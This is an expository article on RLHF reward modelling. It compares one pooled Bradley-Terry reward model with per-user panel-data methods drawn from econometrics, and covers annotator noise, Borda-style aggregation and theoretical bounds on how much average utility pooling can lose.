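# One reward model for everyone or a model of each user: data requirements and implementation complexity in RLHF

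## Preference comparisons, reward models and panel data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give the responses people prefer. A model that has only learned to continue text can write fluently and still answer a question badly, and nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. RLHF therefore has people choose between responses and trains the model on their choices. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method to several older fields, including economics.

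Economists who study choice have long had to account for differences in what people want. In the usual form of RLHF, developers ignore these differences, pool many people's choices and fit a single model of what people prefer. An alternative with roots in econometrics is to record who made each choice and model how people differ. This requires several choices from each person and a more complicated training system, and researchers disagree about whether the results justify the extra data and complexity.

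### The RLHF pipeline

Most later work followed the method OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers that hired contractors had written, then took three further steps.

OpenAI began by collecting comparisons, each a record of a person choosing between two responses to the same prompt. A person who supplies comparisons for training is called an annotator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset that links ratings to the people who gave them. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person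 preferred that reply. Most people would presumably make the same choice, but they might disagree about the pair Lambert shows his students in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, neither of which is wrong. OpenAI's annotators, about 40 contractors, ranked four to nine responses at a time for some 33,000 prompts. Ranking is quicker than judging pairs one by one, since a ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons.

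Developers next build a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They usually start with a language model and replace its final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a score. They then adjust the model until its scores predict the annotators' choices. Lambert points out that this single score has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste.

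In the last step the language model itself, now called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without this penalty the policy can wander off to responses unlike any the annotators saw, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, and collect high scores for bad answers.

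### From choices to scores

Fitting the reward model requires some rule that connects scores to choices, and the rule has to allow for people being a little inconsistent. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a utility $u$ and says that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(u(A)-u(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

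If response A has utility 1.2 and response B has 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the model predicts that A wins with probability $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$. Adding 100 to both utilities wouldn't change this prediction, so we can learn from comparisons how much better one response is than another, but not the absolute quality of either.

The reward model's scores play the part of the utilities, and training adjusts them to minimise the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison, with $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss is

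$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the annotator picked A, as the model predicted, and 1.17 if the annotator picked B. Training lowers the average loss over the whole dataset.

The Bradley-Terry formula takes a prompt and two responses as inputs, but not the person comparing them. If A wins 69 of 100 comparisons with B, the best-fitting difference in reward is 0.8, whether 100 similar people all leaned mildly towards A or 69 people were sure of A and 31 were equally sure of B. Bradley-Terry also implies that preferences are transitive, so someone who tends to prefer A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that real preferences break this rule too, partly because different qualities decide different comparisons.

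Many developers now skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known result that, for any reward function, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels and the log-ratio term can replace the reward model's score in the cross-entropy loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the policy on the comparisons in a single stage, without reinforcement learning or generating new responses. Standard DPO still fits one set of utilities to everyone, so it raises the same questions about pooling as a reward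 model does.

### The same comparisons with a person column

Here are six invented comparisons, each between a short and a detailed answer, in the form that a pooled method uses.

| Comparison | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why is the sky blue? | short | detailed |
| 2 | What causes inflation? | detailed | short |
| 3 | How do vaccines work? | short | detailed |
| 4 | Why is the sky blue? | detailed | short |
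| 5 | How do vaccines work? | detailed | short |
| 6 | What causes inflation? | short | detailed |

Short and detailed answers each win once on every prompt. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these six rows therefore gives both styles the same utility and predicts a 50% chance of either winning. The panel version groups the same rows by the person who made each comparison.

| Person | Comparison | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
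|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | Why is the sky blue? | short | detailed |
| Ana | 3 | How do vaccines work? | short | detailed |
| Ana | 6 | What causes inflation? | short | detailed |
| Ben | 2 | What causes inflation? | detailed | short |
| Ben | 4 | Why is the sky blue? | detailed | short |
| Ben | 5 | How do vaccines work? | detailed | short |

Now it looks as though Ana likes short answers and Ben likes detailed ones. The person column makes it possible to tell heterogeneity, meaning stable differences between people, from random noise in their choices. Six rows are weak evidence, though, because even if Ana and Ben chose at random, there would be about a one in sixteen chance that both stuck to one style throughout. The column is useful only because names repeat in it. If six people had made one comparison each, it would add no more information than the row numbers. Any code that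 stays the same for each person across comparisons can replace the real names.

### Panel data in econometrics

Economists use the term panel data for repeated observations of the same units, such as people, households or firms. In the manual for *cmxtmixlogit*, a command in the statistics package Stata, the term refers to repeated choices by the same decision makers, typically at different times. The command fits a mixed logit, the standard econometric model for people whose tastes differ. An ordinary logit, of which Bradley-Terry is the two-option case, gives everyone the same tastes. A mixed logit lets tastes vary from person to person according to some distribution, often a bell curve, and estimates the shape of that distribution. McFadden and Train proved in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate any model in which people choose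 the option with the highest utility.

Revelt and Train (1998), in *Mixed Logit With Repeated Choices*, applied the model to households choosing between standard and efficient appliances, and allowed for similarity among one customer's choices. Suppose half the population picks the short answer 90% of the time and the other half picks it 10% of the time. If we don't know which half Ana belongs to, she has a 50% chance of picking the short answer in any one comparison. Treating three comparisons as independent gives a probability of $0.5^3 = 0.125$ that she picks it every time. A panel model instead calculates the probability of the whole sequence for each type of person and then averages over types, which gives $0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 = 0.365$, nearly three times as high. Sequences like hers are more common in a divided population than in one where everyone chooses at random,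 so repeated choices reveal how much tastes vary.

Applying Bayes' rule to the same numbers gives the chance that Ana belongs to the group that likes short answers, which is above 99% after she has chosen three of them. Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, did this with real customers, who each made 8 to 12 choices among hypothetical electricity suppliers. They estimated the population's tastes, used each customer's earlier choices to locate that customer within the population, and then predicted the last choice, which they had held back. These predictions were far more accurate than those based on the population's tastes alone.

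They also ran a simulation in which they knew every customer's true tastes. The average error in a customer's estimated taste was 0.8 with no observed choices, 0.72 after one, about 0.45 after ten and 0.25 after fifty. This was an easy case, because only two tastes varied and they gave the procedure the true population distribution. A reward model's final layer may use thousands of features (4,096 if it is built on LLaMA 7B, according to Liu and colleagues), and ten choices are too few to learn a separate weight for each.

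RLHF papers sometimes call panel-data methods "panel data heuristics". A heuristic is a procedure that often works but is not guaranteed to find the right answer. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses the phrase and gives the example of an algorithm that sorts people into groups and may settle on a poor sorting. The paper promotes a rival method, so the word carries some criticism. It is fair for many of the algorithms in use, but using panel data does not in itself make a method a heuristic. The mixed logit estimator in Revelt and Train's work is consistent, meaning that it converges on the true values as data accumulate, provided the model is correct and the simulation behind it is fine enough. Even so, Revelt and Train warn that the search for the best fit can stop at a local optimum.

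### Two goals and two groups of people

Revelt and Train's two stages correspond to two goals that discussions of RLHF often treat as one. One is to estimate the average utility that a population assigns to a response, in order to train one policy for everyone. The other is to predict each person's preferences, in order to serve people separately.

*Individual-Level Parameters* (Train, 2003) gives an example of how much individual tastes can differ from the average. Some anglers like having a campground at their fishing site because they can stay the night, while others dislike the crowds and noise. A mixed logit model estimated the mean taste for campgrounds at 0.116 and the standard deviation at 1.655, which implies that 53% of anglers like them and 47% do not. An authority making one decision for everyone could use the average, which very slightly favours building a campground, but a guide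 advising one particular angler learns almost nothing from it.

Panel data can be used to estimate average utility or to predict individual preferences. Aouad and colleagues test a panel-data algorithm only on how well it recovers the average. A pooled reward model can only learn one set of scores for all users, and when people disagree it does not in general recover average utility. The choice of goal matters when interpreting experiments, because a method may predict individuals well and still be no better for training a single policy, or the reverse. A user-level reward model, whose score depends on the user, is worth building only for individual prediction.

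Serving people separately also depends on whose comparisons the developer has, because the people who use the finished model may not be the ones who annotated its training data. For InstructGPT, the two groups were mostly different. OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts, but contractors judged the responses. The contractors were mainly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed OpenAI's instructions and guessed at what the customer had wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these guesses might be wrong. They also reported that annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and that most comparisons came from a single annotator because of cost.

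A developer could assign a code to each of those contractors and learn much about how the 40 people differ. That might improve an estimate of the average, at least for people like them. But the developer would still not know which of the 40 a new customer resembles, so a user-level reward model also needs some evidence from the customer. Products can collect this evidence directly. ChatGPT, for example, has shown users two responses side by side and asked which they prefer, so users who answer also serve as annotators. Lambert lists as an open question whether the labels people give at work carry over to end users at all.

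Researchers have taken three broad positions on how to handle these differences. Some defend the pooled reward model, arguing that one score fitted to everyone's comparisons serves most purposes well enough and that its simplicity is a major advantage. Others favor panel-data methods, arguing that people differ too much and too consistently for a pooled model, and that developers should collect several comparisons from each person and model the differences. A third group accepts that pooling distorts the result but would correct the shared model, either by changing its loss function, as Aouad and colleagues do with their sign estimator, or by collecting one small extra signal.

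## The case for one reward model for everyone

Pooling annotators' comparisons reduces sampling error. Suppose 40 annotators each compare 25 pairs of short and detailed answers, 1,000 comparisons in all, and choose the short answer about half the time. The pooled estimate of that rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 10 points for an estimate from one annotator's 25 comparisons. The pooled estimate ignores whatever is distinctive about the annotator, but it is still the better guess for anyone whose true rate is within about ten points of the average. Panel-data methods allow estimates between the pooled and individual ones, but with few comparisons per person these stay close to the population's average. Much of what a reward model must learn, such as whether a summary leaves out the main point, also has little to do with personal taste, so every annotator's comparisons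 help with it.

A pooled model also has simple data requirements. Developers can mix contractors' choices with anonymous votes from a website, and they don't have to keep records that link people to their opinions. They can also add comparisons that no person made. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a description of the ocean in lowercase letters. A program can check which response followed the instruction and label the pair, so the label doesn't come from any particular person.

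A developer who plans to release only one policy must eventually combine Ana's and Ben's tastes into one score, however carefully they have been measured. That policy can still treat the two users differently, because the reward model's input includes the prompt. If Ana asks for two paragraphs at most, the reward model can learn to score a two-paragraph response higher. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT followed explicit limits of this kind more often than GPT-3 did. On this view, users state their individual wishes in the prompt, and the reward model only has to learn that responses should respect them. This works less well for wishes people can't put into words or don't bother to type.

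Theorists disagree about how much average utility a pooled model loses when people's preferences differ. Gölz and colleagues showed in 2025 that the loss can grow exponentially with a parameter for how consistently people choose the option they prefer. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* by analyzing RLHF in which the developer clips the reward to a fixed range, and they call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

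For some qualities, developers don't want the score to depend on the person. OpenAI told its annotators that if someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good response rejects the premise. Some users might prefer a response that plays along, but few people would want a reward model to learn this about them. Under instructions like these, annotators are partly judging responses against a written standard, so they can get a comparison wrong. The standard still leaves room for taste, because OpenAI asked annotators to decide borderline cases by which response they would rather receive from an assistant. It also changed between training and evaluation. Annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences.

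### OpenAI's contractors

People usually cite InstructGPT as evidence that a reward model trained on a few people's preferences can serve others. OpenAI hired contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. OpenAI screened candidates on how well they spotted sensitive content, how often they ranked responses as the researchers did, and how well they wrote responses to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgements, but made the final choice subjectively. They kept the team small so that they could answer the contractors' questions in a shared chat room.

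OpenAI also hired a second group of contractors, whom it did not screen and who supplied no training data. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the screened contractors did (72.6%). They also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened group. Annotators chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT was a very large improvement despite whatever is lost by pooling annotators' preferences.

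To test the reward model itself, the researchers divided the training contractors into five groups. They trained it on the choices of four groups, predicted the choices of the fifth, and repeated this for each group in turn. Accuracy was 69.6% for contractors left out of training and 72.4% for contractors included in it.

Disagreement among annotators limits how well any shared score can do, which is partly why these figures look low. When two annotators agree 72.6% of the time, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual's choice between 73% and 84% of the time. The lower figure applies if the disagreement is concentrated in response pairs that split annotators evenly, and the higher one if it is spread equally over all pairs. The reward model was therefore anywhere from close to the limit for a pooled model to about eleven points short of it. A model given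 the annotator's identity could in principle exceed that limit.

The small drop for unseen contractors is good evidence that the reward model had not just memorised particular people's habits, but weaker evidence that people are alike. If every group contains the same mix of people with different preferences, a pooled model will predict a new group about as well as an old one without describing anyone in either group accurately. OpenAI had also selected these contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers, and gave them all the same instructions. Ouyang and colleagues called for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about the right behaviour.

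### What supplies the reward now

The pooled reward model is still common in the training pipelines that developers have described publicly, though it has changed and is now used alongside other methods. Lambert says that almost everyone who trains on preferences still reduces them to a chosen and a rejected response. NVIDIA, a chip maker that also releases open language models, reports in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) that it trained one reward model on its own HelpSteer3 dataset, a selection of votes from the chatbot comparison site Arena, and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same mixture. Its reward model receives the conversation so far, the user's request and two responses, and writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each response before scoring and ranking them. Developers call this a generative reward model, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies in which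 such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry reward models.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two sources of reward that have developed alongside human preferences. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check a response against a known solution or run tests on it. For open-ended tasks, developers write a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. A language model judges the response on each criterion, and the system combines the marks into a single score. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that training on a mixture of checkable problems and rubrics has worked better than training on either alone.

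*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, October 2026) combines all of these. During reinforcement learning, the system sends each sample to either a verifier or a reward model. NVIDIA also trains a separate "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data. The reward model compares each of the teacher's responses with one from another, fixed model and averages the scores across a rubric. The larger of the two Nemotron models then learns from this teacher on 20% of prompts in one stage of training and 30% in the next.

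The Chinese company DeepSeek has moved further from human comparisons. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it uses rules and tests for tasks whose answers are easy to verify. For other tasks, it has dropped the conventional reward model, and the policy itself grades responses against rubrics. DeepSeek trains the policy to answer and to grade at the same time, using only a small set of human annotations.

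The shift strengthens the case for pooling where answers are checkable, since a program that passes its tests passes them for everybody. But human preferences are now used mostly in chat, where tastes probably differ more. Rubrics don't remove this difficulty, because a system that averages a rubric's marks for brevity and thoroughness makes the same trade-off for Ana as for Ben.

NVIDIA and DeepSeek both describe a shared reward, but they are unusually open about their methods. Lambert points out that most industrial RLHF is done in private, so public reports can't rule out that some company fits user-level reward models.

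### Taste or noise

Pooling everyone's comparisons into one reward model is easiest to defend if annotators disagree mostly by accident. Random mistakes average out as comparisons accumulate, while a model of each person may learn that person's mistakes as preferences. Researchers noticed early on that annotators disagree a great deal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers agreed with hired annotators on only 46% of summarisation judgements, where guessing among the four options would have given 25%. It also reports significant disagreement even between people who understood the task the same way and were trying to be consistent.

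Some developers respond by changing the minority's labels to match the majority's. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human comparisons in two public datasets, then reversed every comparison that the reward model scored the other way. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a collection of chatbot conversations, and 20% in TL;DR, a collection of summaries. DPO improved the policy more after the reversals than with the original labels. We should expect this if most of the reversed choices were mistakes, but it could also happen if they were real preferences. If three quarters of annotators liked detailed answers and one quarter liked short ones, the same procedure would reverse the minority's choices, and most judges would like the result.

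In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people choose between responses, then secretly presented the one they had rejected as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. People evidently hold many of these preferences loosely, although someone who misses a swap could still make the original choice again if asked.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 cases in PRISM in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Among 44 contradictions about exactly the same exchange, the researchers judged that 25 came from people with no real opinion and 14 from people who had made up an opinion on the spot.

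They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. This much higher figure seems to come from a larger pool of pairs in which the prompts match but the responses need not. If so, many of the apparent inconsistencies are ordinary preferences for one response over another.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 100 people of how harmful various prompts are. When two prompts made the same request in different words, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, then gave zero to a reworded version. A safety score should not follow that second rating, so the example supports the claims that annotators' ratings are noisy and that safety standards should be shared.

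Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with a random selection of that person's ratings. They then drew five annotators at a time for each prompt and recorded whether a majority rated its harm above 50. The most quoted result is that filtering out the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also rated harm 13 points higher on average.

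Errors that lean in one direction don't cancel, so a larger pooled dataset would not fix this. But the filter may not remove only errors. Two prompts about privacy can differ greatly in harm, and an annotator who thinks so will give ratings that vary a lot within the theme. The more permissive half may hold a different view, in which case the filter replaces one group's judgement with another's. In the appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the consistent half voted and for 11 when only the inconsistent half did. Some of the effect therefore comes from changing who votes, regardless of which half stays.

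The results are also based on ratings, and someone who uses a 100-point scale differently from day to day may still choose the same response in a direct comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between responses of clearly different quality probably reflect stable preferences. They leave open whether filtering annotators produces a better reward model.

Above all, people can be inconsistent and still differ greatly from one another. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show what it would take to separate the two. Count a choice of response A as $+1$ and of response B as $-1$, and let $m$ be the average answer a person would give if asked the same question many times. Anonymous forced choices reveal the population's mean of $m$ but not how widely it varies from person to person. That variance, written $\tau$, measures stable disagreement.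 If the researcher asks some people twice, and their two answers are independent apart from their stable preference, then

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one person gives two different answers. The table applies this to four invented populations that all split evenly between A and B.

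| Population | Two people disagree | One person changes answer | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires a choice | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Half choose A 90% of the time, half choose it 10% | 50% | 18% | 0.64 |
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 50% | 0% | 1 |

Asking people the same question again separates the last two populations from the rest, but only a "no preference" option can distinguish the first two from each other. People in the third row change their answers 18% of the time even though their population is deeply divided, so self-contradiction is weak evidence for pooling. OpenAI's contractors disagreed with one another on 27% of comparisons. That disagreement was all noise if each contractor would also have reversed 27% of their own choices, but almost none of it was noise if they would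 have reversed hardly any.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data. People who remember their first answer will also seem more consistent than they are, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest putting at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add about 5% to the cost of annotation, which is a modest amount for finding out how much of the disagreement is stable.

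Even stable disagreement between annotators may come from how they interpret the instructions rather than from their tastes. One may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Clearer instructions could resolve that disagreement without replacing the pooled model, but they wouldn't change a difference in taste, such as Ana's dislike of long answers.

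## What a single reward model learns when people disagree

Suppose a developer has clarified the instructions and the remaining disagreement is a matter of taste. The developer can still fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons, and with enough data its scores will converge. In general, those scores don't rank responses by average utility, and collecting more anonymous comparisons won't correct them.

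### Different populations, identical data

Aouad and colleagues illustrate the problem with two responses and two types of people. Call the responses A and B, and let everyone value B at 0. Suppose 70% of people value A at +1 and the other 30% value it at −10. The average utility of A is then

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-10) = -2.3,$$

so a developer who wants to maximise average utility should train the policy to give B.

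Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone in the majority chooses A with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.731$. Someone in the minority chooses it about once in 22,000 comparisons. Across the whole population, A wins this share of comparisons:

$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-10) \approx 0.512.$$

A pooled reward model has to match that rate with a single score difference, which is about +0.05. It therefore ranks A above B, although people would on average be much better off with B.

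The mistake comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which is steep near zero and almost flat beyond about ±5. Someone who values A at −5 already rejects it more than 99% of the time, so doubling their dislike hardly changes their choices. If the minority valued A at −3, A's average utility across all users would be −0.2 and its fitted utility +0.10. If they valued it at −1,000, the average would fall to about −299, but the fitted utility would fall only to +0.05.

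Many other populations produce the same win rate, including these:

| Population | Share of comparisons A wins | Average utility of A |
|---|---|---|
| 70% value A at +1, 30% at −10 | 51.2% | −2.3 |
| Everyone values A at +0.05 | 51.2% | +0.05 |
| 33.2% value A at +10, 66.8% at −1 | 51.2% | +2.7 |

If each person makes one comparison, we can learn only the win rate from this pair, and more data only lets us estimate the 51.2% more precisely. We therefore cannot identify average utility from anonymous comparisons unless we assume something about how tastes vary. Even asking everyone the same question twice would barely distinguish the two divided populations, whose averages have opposite signs, since 37% of the first and 38% of the last would choose A both times. Asking a third time would help more, since 27% of the first and 35% of the last would choose A all three times.

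Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that with at least two responses and two types of people, no method can learn from anonymous comparisons how responses rank by average utility, whatever continuous function connects utilities to choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already proved a version of this for people who always choose the response they value more.

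*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out one exception. If the chance of choosing A rose linearly with its utility, the average utility could be calculated exactly from the win rate. But a probability can't exceed 1, so the relationship could be linear only over a limited range of utilities.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how this could matter. A company trains an assistant for American students applying to college and asks its customers which responses they find helpful. Most of them come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less often, which saves most students a little reading but leaves poorer students without information they need to afford college. As in the two-type population, a large group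 cares slightly and a small one cares a great deal.

### Who has more influence

Real reward models have to score many responses, and they do so by their features. Let $\theta$ be a list of one person's tastes, with a weight for each feature, and let $X$ be the difference in features between two responses. The person chooses the first response with probability $\sigma(X^\top\theta)$. Fitting one set of weights $\hat\theta$ to everyone's comparisons means solving

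$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(X^\top\hat\theta)\,X\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(X^\top\theta)\,X\big],$$

where the right-hand side averages over people as well as pairs of responses.

Aouad and colleagues solve this for feature differences that follow a bell curve. Stein's lemma, a standard result about normal distributions, lets them replace the logistic function with its slope, which gives

$$\hat\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\big[w(\theta)\,\theta\big], \qquad w(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma'(X^\top\theta)\big].$$

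The slope $\sigma'$ equals $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is also the variance of a choice between two options. It is 0.25 for someone who picks each response half the time and about 0.01 for someone who picks one response 99% of the time. The pooled model therefore weights each person's tastes by this variance, so people who choose more consistently get less weight.

The paper then claims, incorrectly, that the people who care most are ignored in the limit because $w(\theta)\,\theta$ shrinks to zero as tastes grow stronger. The weight $w$ shrinks to zero, but the tastes it multiplies grow at the same rate. For independent features with variance 1, Stein's lemma implies that the length of $w(\theta)\,\theta$ rises towards $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. Someone whose $\theta$ has length 1 contributes 0.21, and someone with the same tastes held ten times as strongly contributes 0.39.

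Strong preferences therefore have some influence, though it is limited. In the two-type example, including the minority lowers the fitted utility of A from +1 to +0.05. In a later summary, Aouad and colleagues make the milder claim that the standard approach gives strong preferences too little influence.

The reweighting can also make the pooled model favour a feature that the population on average does not. Aouad and colleagues construct a case with two features, which we can call detail and humour. Half of the population gives detail a weight of 2 and humour −1, and the other half gives detail 0 and humour 1. On average, people like detail and are indifferent to humour. But those who like humour have weaker tastes overall, so their choices are more variable and count for more. Under the formula, the pooled model gives humour almost a quarter of the weight it gives detail.

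### Pooling as a voting rule

We can also describe the pooled model without assuming anything about features. Suppose the reward model can give each response any score, and developers compare every pair equally often. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model then ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one chosen at random. The name comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule.

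Halpern and colleagues prove that the response with the highest Borda count must have the highest score. Minimising the cross-entropy loss makes each response's average predicted win rate equal to its average observed win rate, and predicted win rates rise with the score.

Borda's rule favours responses that many people find acceptable. Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of people.

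| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility, but the pooled model scores it highest because it beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons. Two of the three types prefer it only slightly to their least favorite, while the type that objects has a much stronger preference.

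Borda counts also depend on which responses developers include in the comparisons. In another example from the same paper, two equally common types of people choose among three responses:

| Response | First type | Second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average utility and narrowly beats response 1 when people compare them directly. But response 1 wins 57% of its comparisons with response 3, while response 2 wins only 52%. The pooled model therefore ranks response 2 first when response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but ranks response 1 first when that share is 4%. The ranking changes even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences.

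To see how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the US-based Pew Research Center. They divided respondents by political leaning, inferred each group's utility for every answer from how often the group gave it, and calculated Borda rankings under different sampling frequencies. Changing the frequencies could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top choice for 136. For half of the questions whose rankings could change, shifting 23% of the sampling from some answers to others was enough.

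One question, put to 5,101 people, was how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, the pooled method gave its top rank to the third of the four answers, which was no group's favourite. The last answer, "not at all likely", had the highest average utility.

The test shows that the problem in the examples above can also occur in survey data, but it doesn't measure how often deployed reward models go wrong. The researchers searched for any sampling frequencies that would change a ranking. They found none for 80% of the questions, and a developer may never use the frequencies they found for the rest. Survey answers also differ from comparisons between a chatbot's responses.

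Language models may make the sampling problem worse, because they often write one answer in many slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that adding near-copies of a response can change the scores a standard reward model gives to other responses. They also note that many developers replace the votes on each pair of responses with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then follows a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

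Both descriptions assume that the reward model can score each response separately. In practice, every score depends on the same set of parameters, so a change that improves the fit on some pairs may worsen it on others. Halpern and colleagues report that, for reward models that score a fixed set of features, the model that best fits all the comparisons may rank two responses in the wrong order even if every annotator prefers the same one.

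### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility pooling can lose. They define a method's distortion as the average utility of the best possible policy divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population on which the method does worst. A distortion of 2 means that the method can achieve as little as half the best possible average utility.

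They give each person utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that A beats B with probability $\sigma(c\,(u(A)-u(B)))$. On the scale used in the two-type example, $c$ is the largest difference in utility a person can have between A and B. They get the following results when $c$ is large and data is unlimited.

| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least about $c/2$ |
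| RLHF without a KL penalty | at least about $c$, at most about $c^2/4$ |
| RLHF with a policy kept close to its starting point | can grow exponentially with $c$ |

The lower bound for all methods comes from a population in which a small minority values one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The majority values the special response at 0 and every other response at slightly more than 0. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that every pair of responses splits people evenly. Anonymous comparisons then can't reveal which response is special, even though its average utility is about $c/2$ times that of any other.

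If people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, $c$ is about 4.6. The exact version of the lower bound on distortion is then 2.34, and RLHF without a KL penalty has a distortion of at most 5.5. To cover people who oppose a response as strongly as the minority does in the two-type example, $c$ would have to be at least 10, and at 10 the lower bound is 5. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win comparisons against rival policies, has a distortion equal to the lower bound.

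The exponential loss can arise when most comparisons involve a popular response that the policy almost never gives and that the KL penalty stops it from adopting. The reward model fits those comparisons well but may misjudge two other responses that annotators rarely compared. The policy has to choose between those two and may pick the much worse one. If developers choose the two responses in each pair together, instead of drawing them independently, the distortion of RLHF can be arbitrarily large, even for a fixed $c$.

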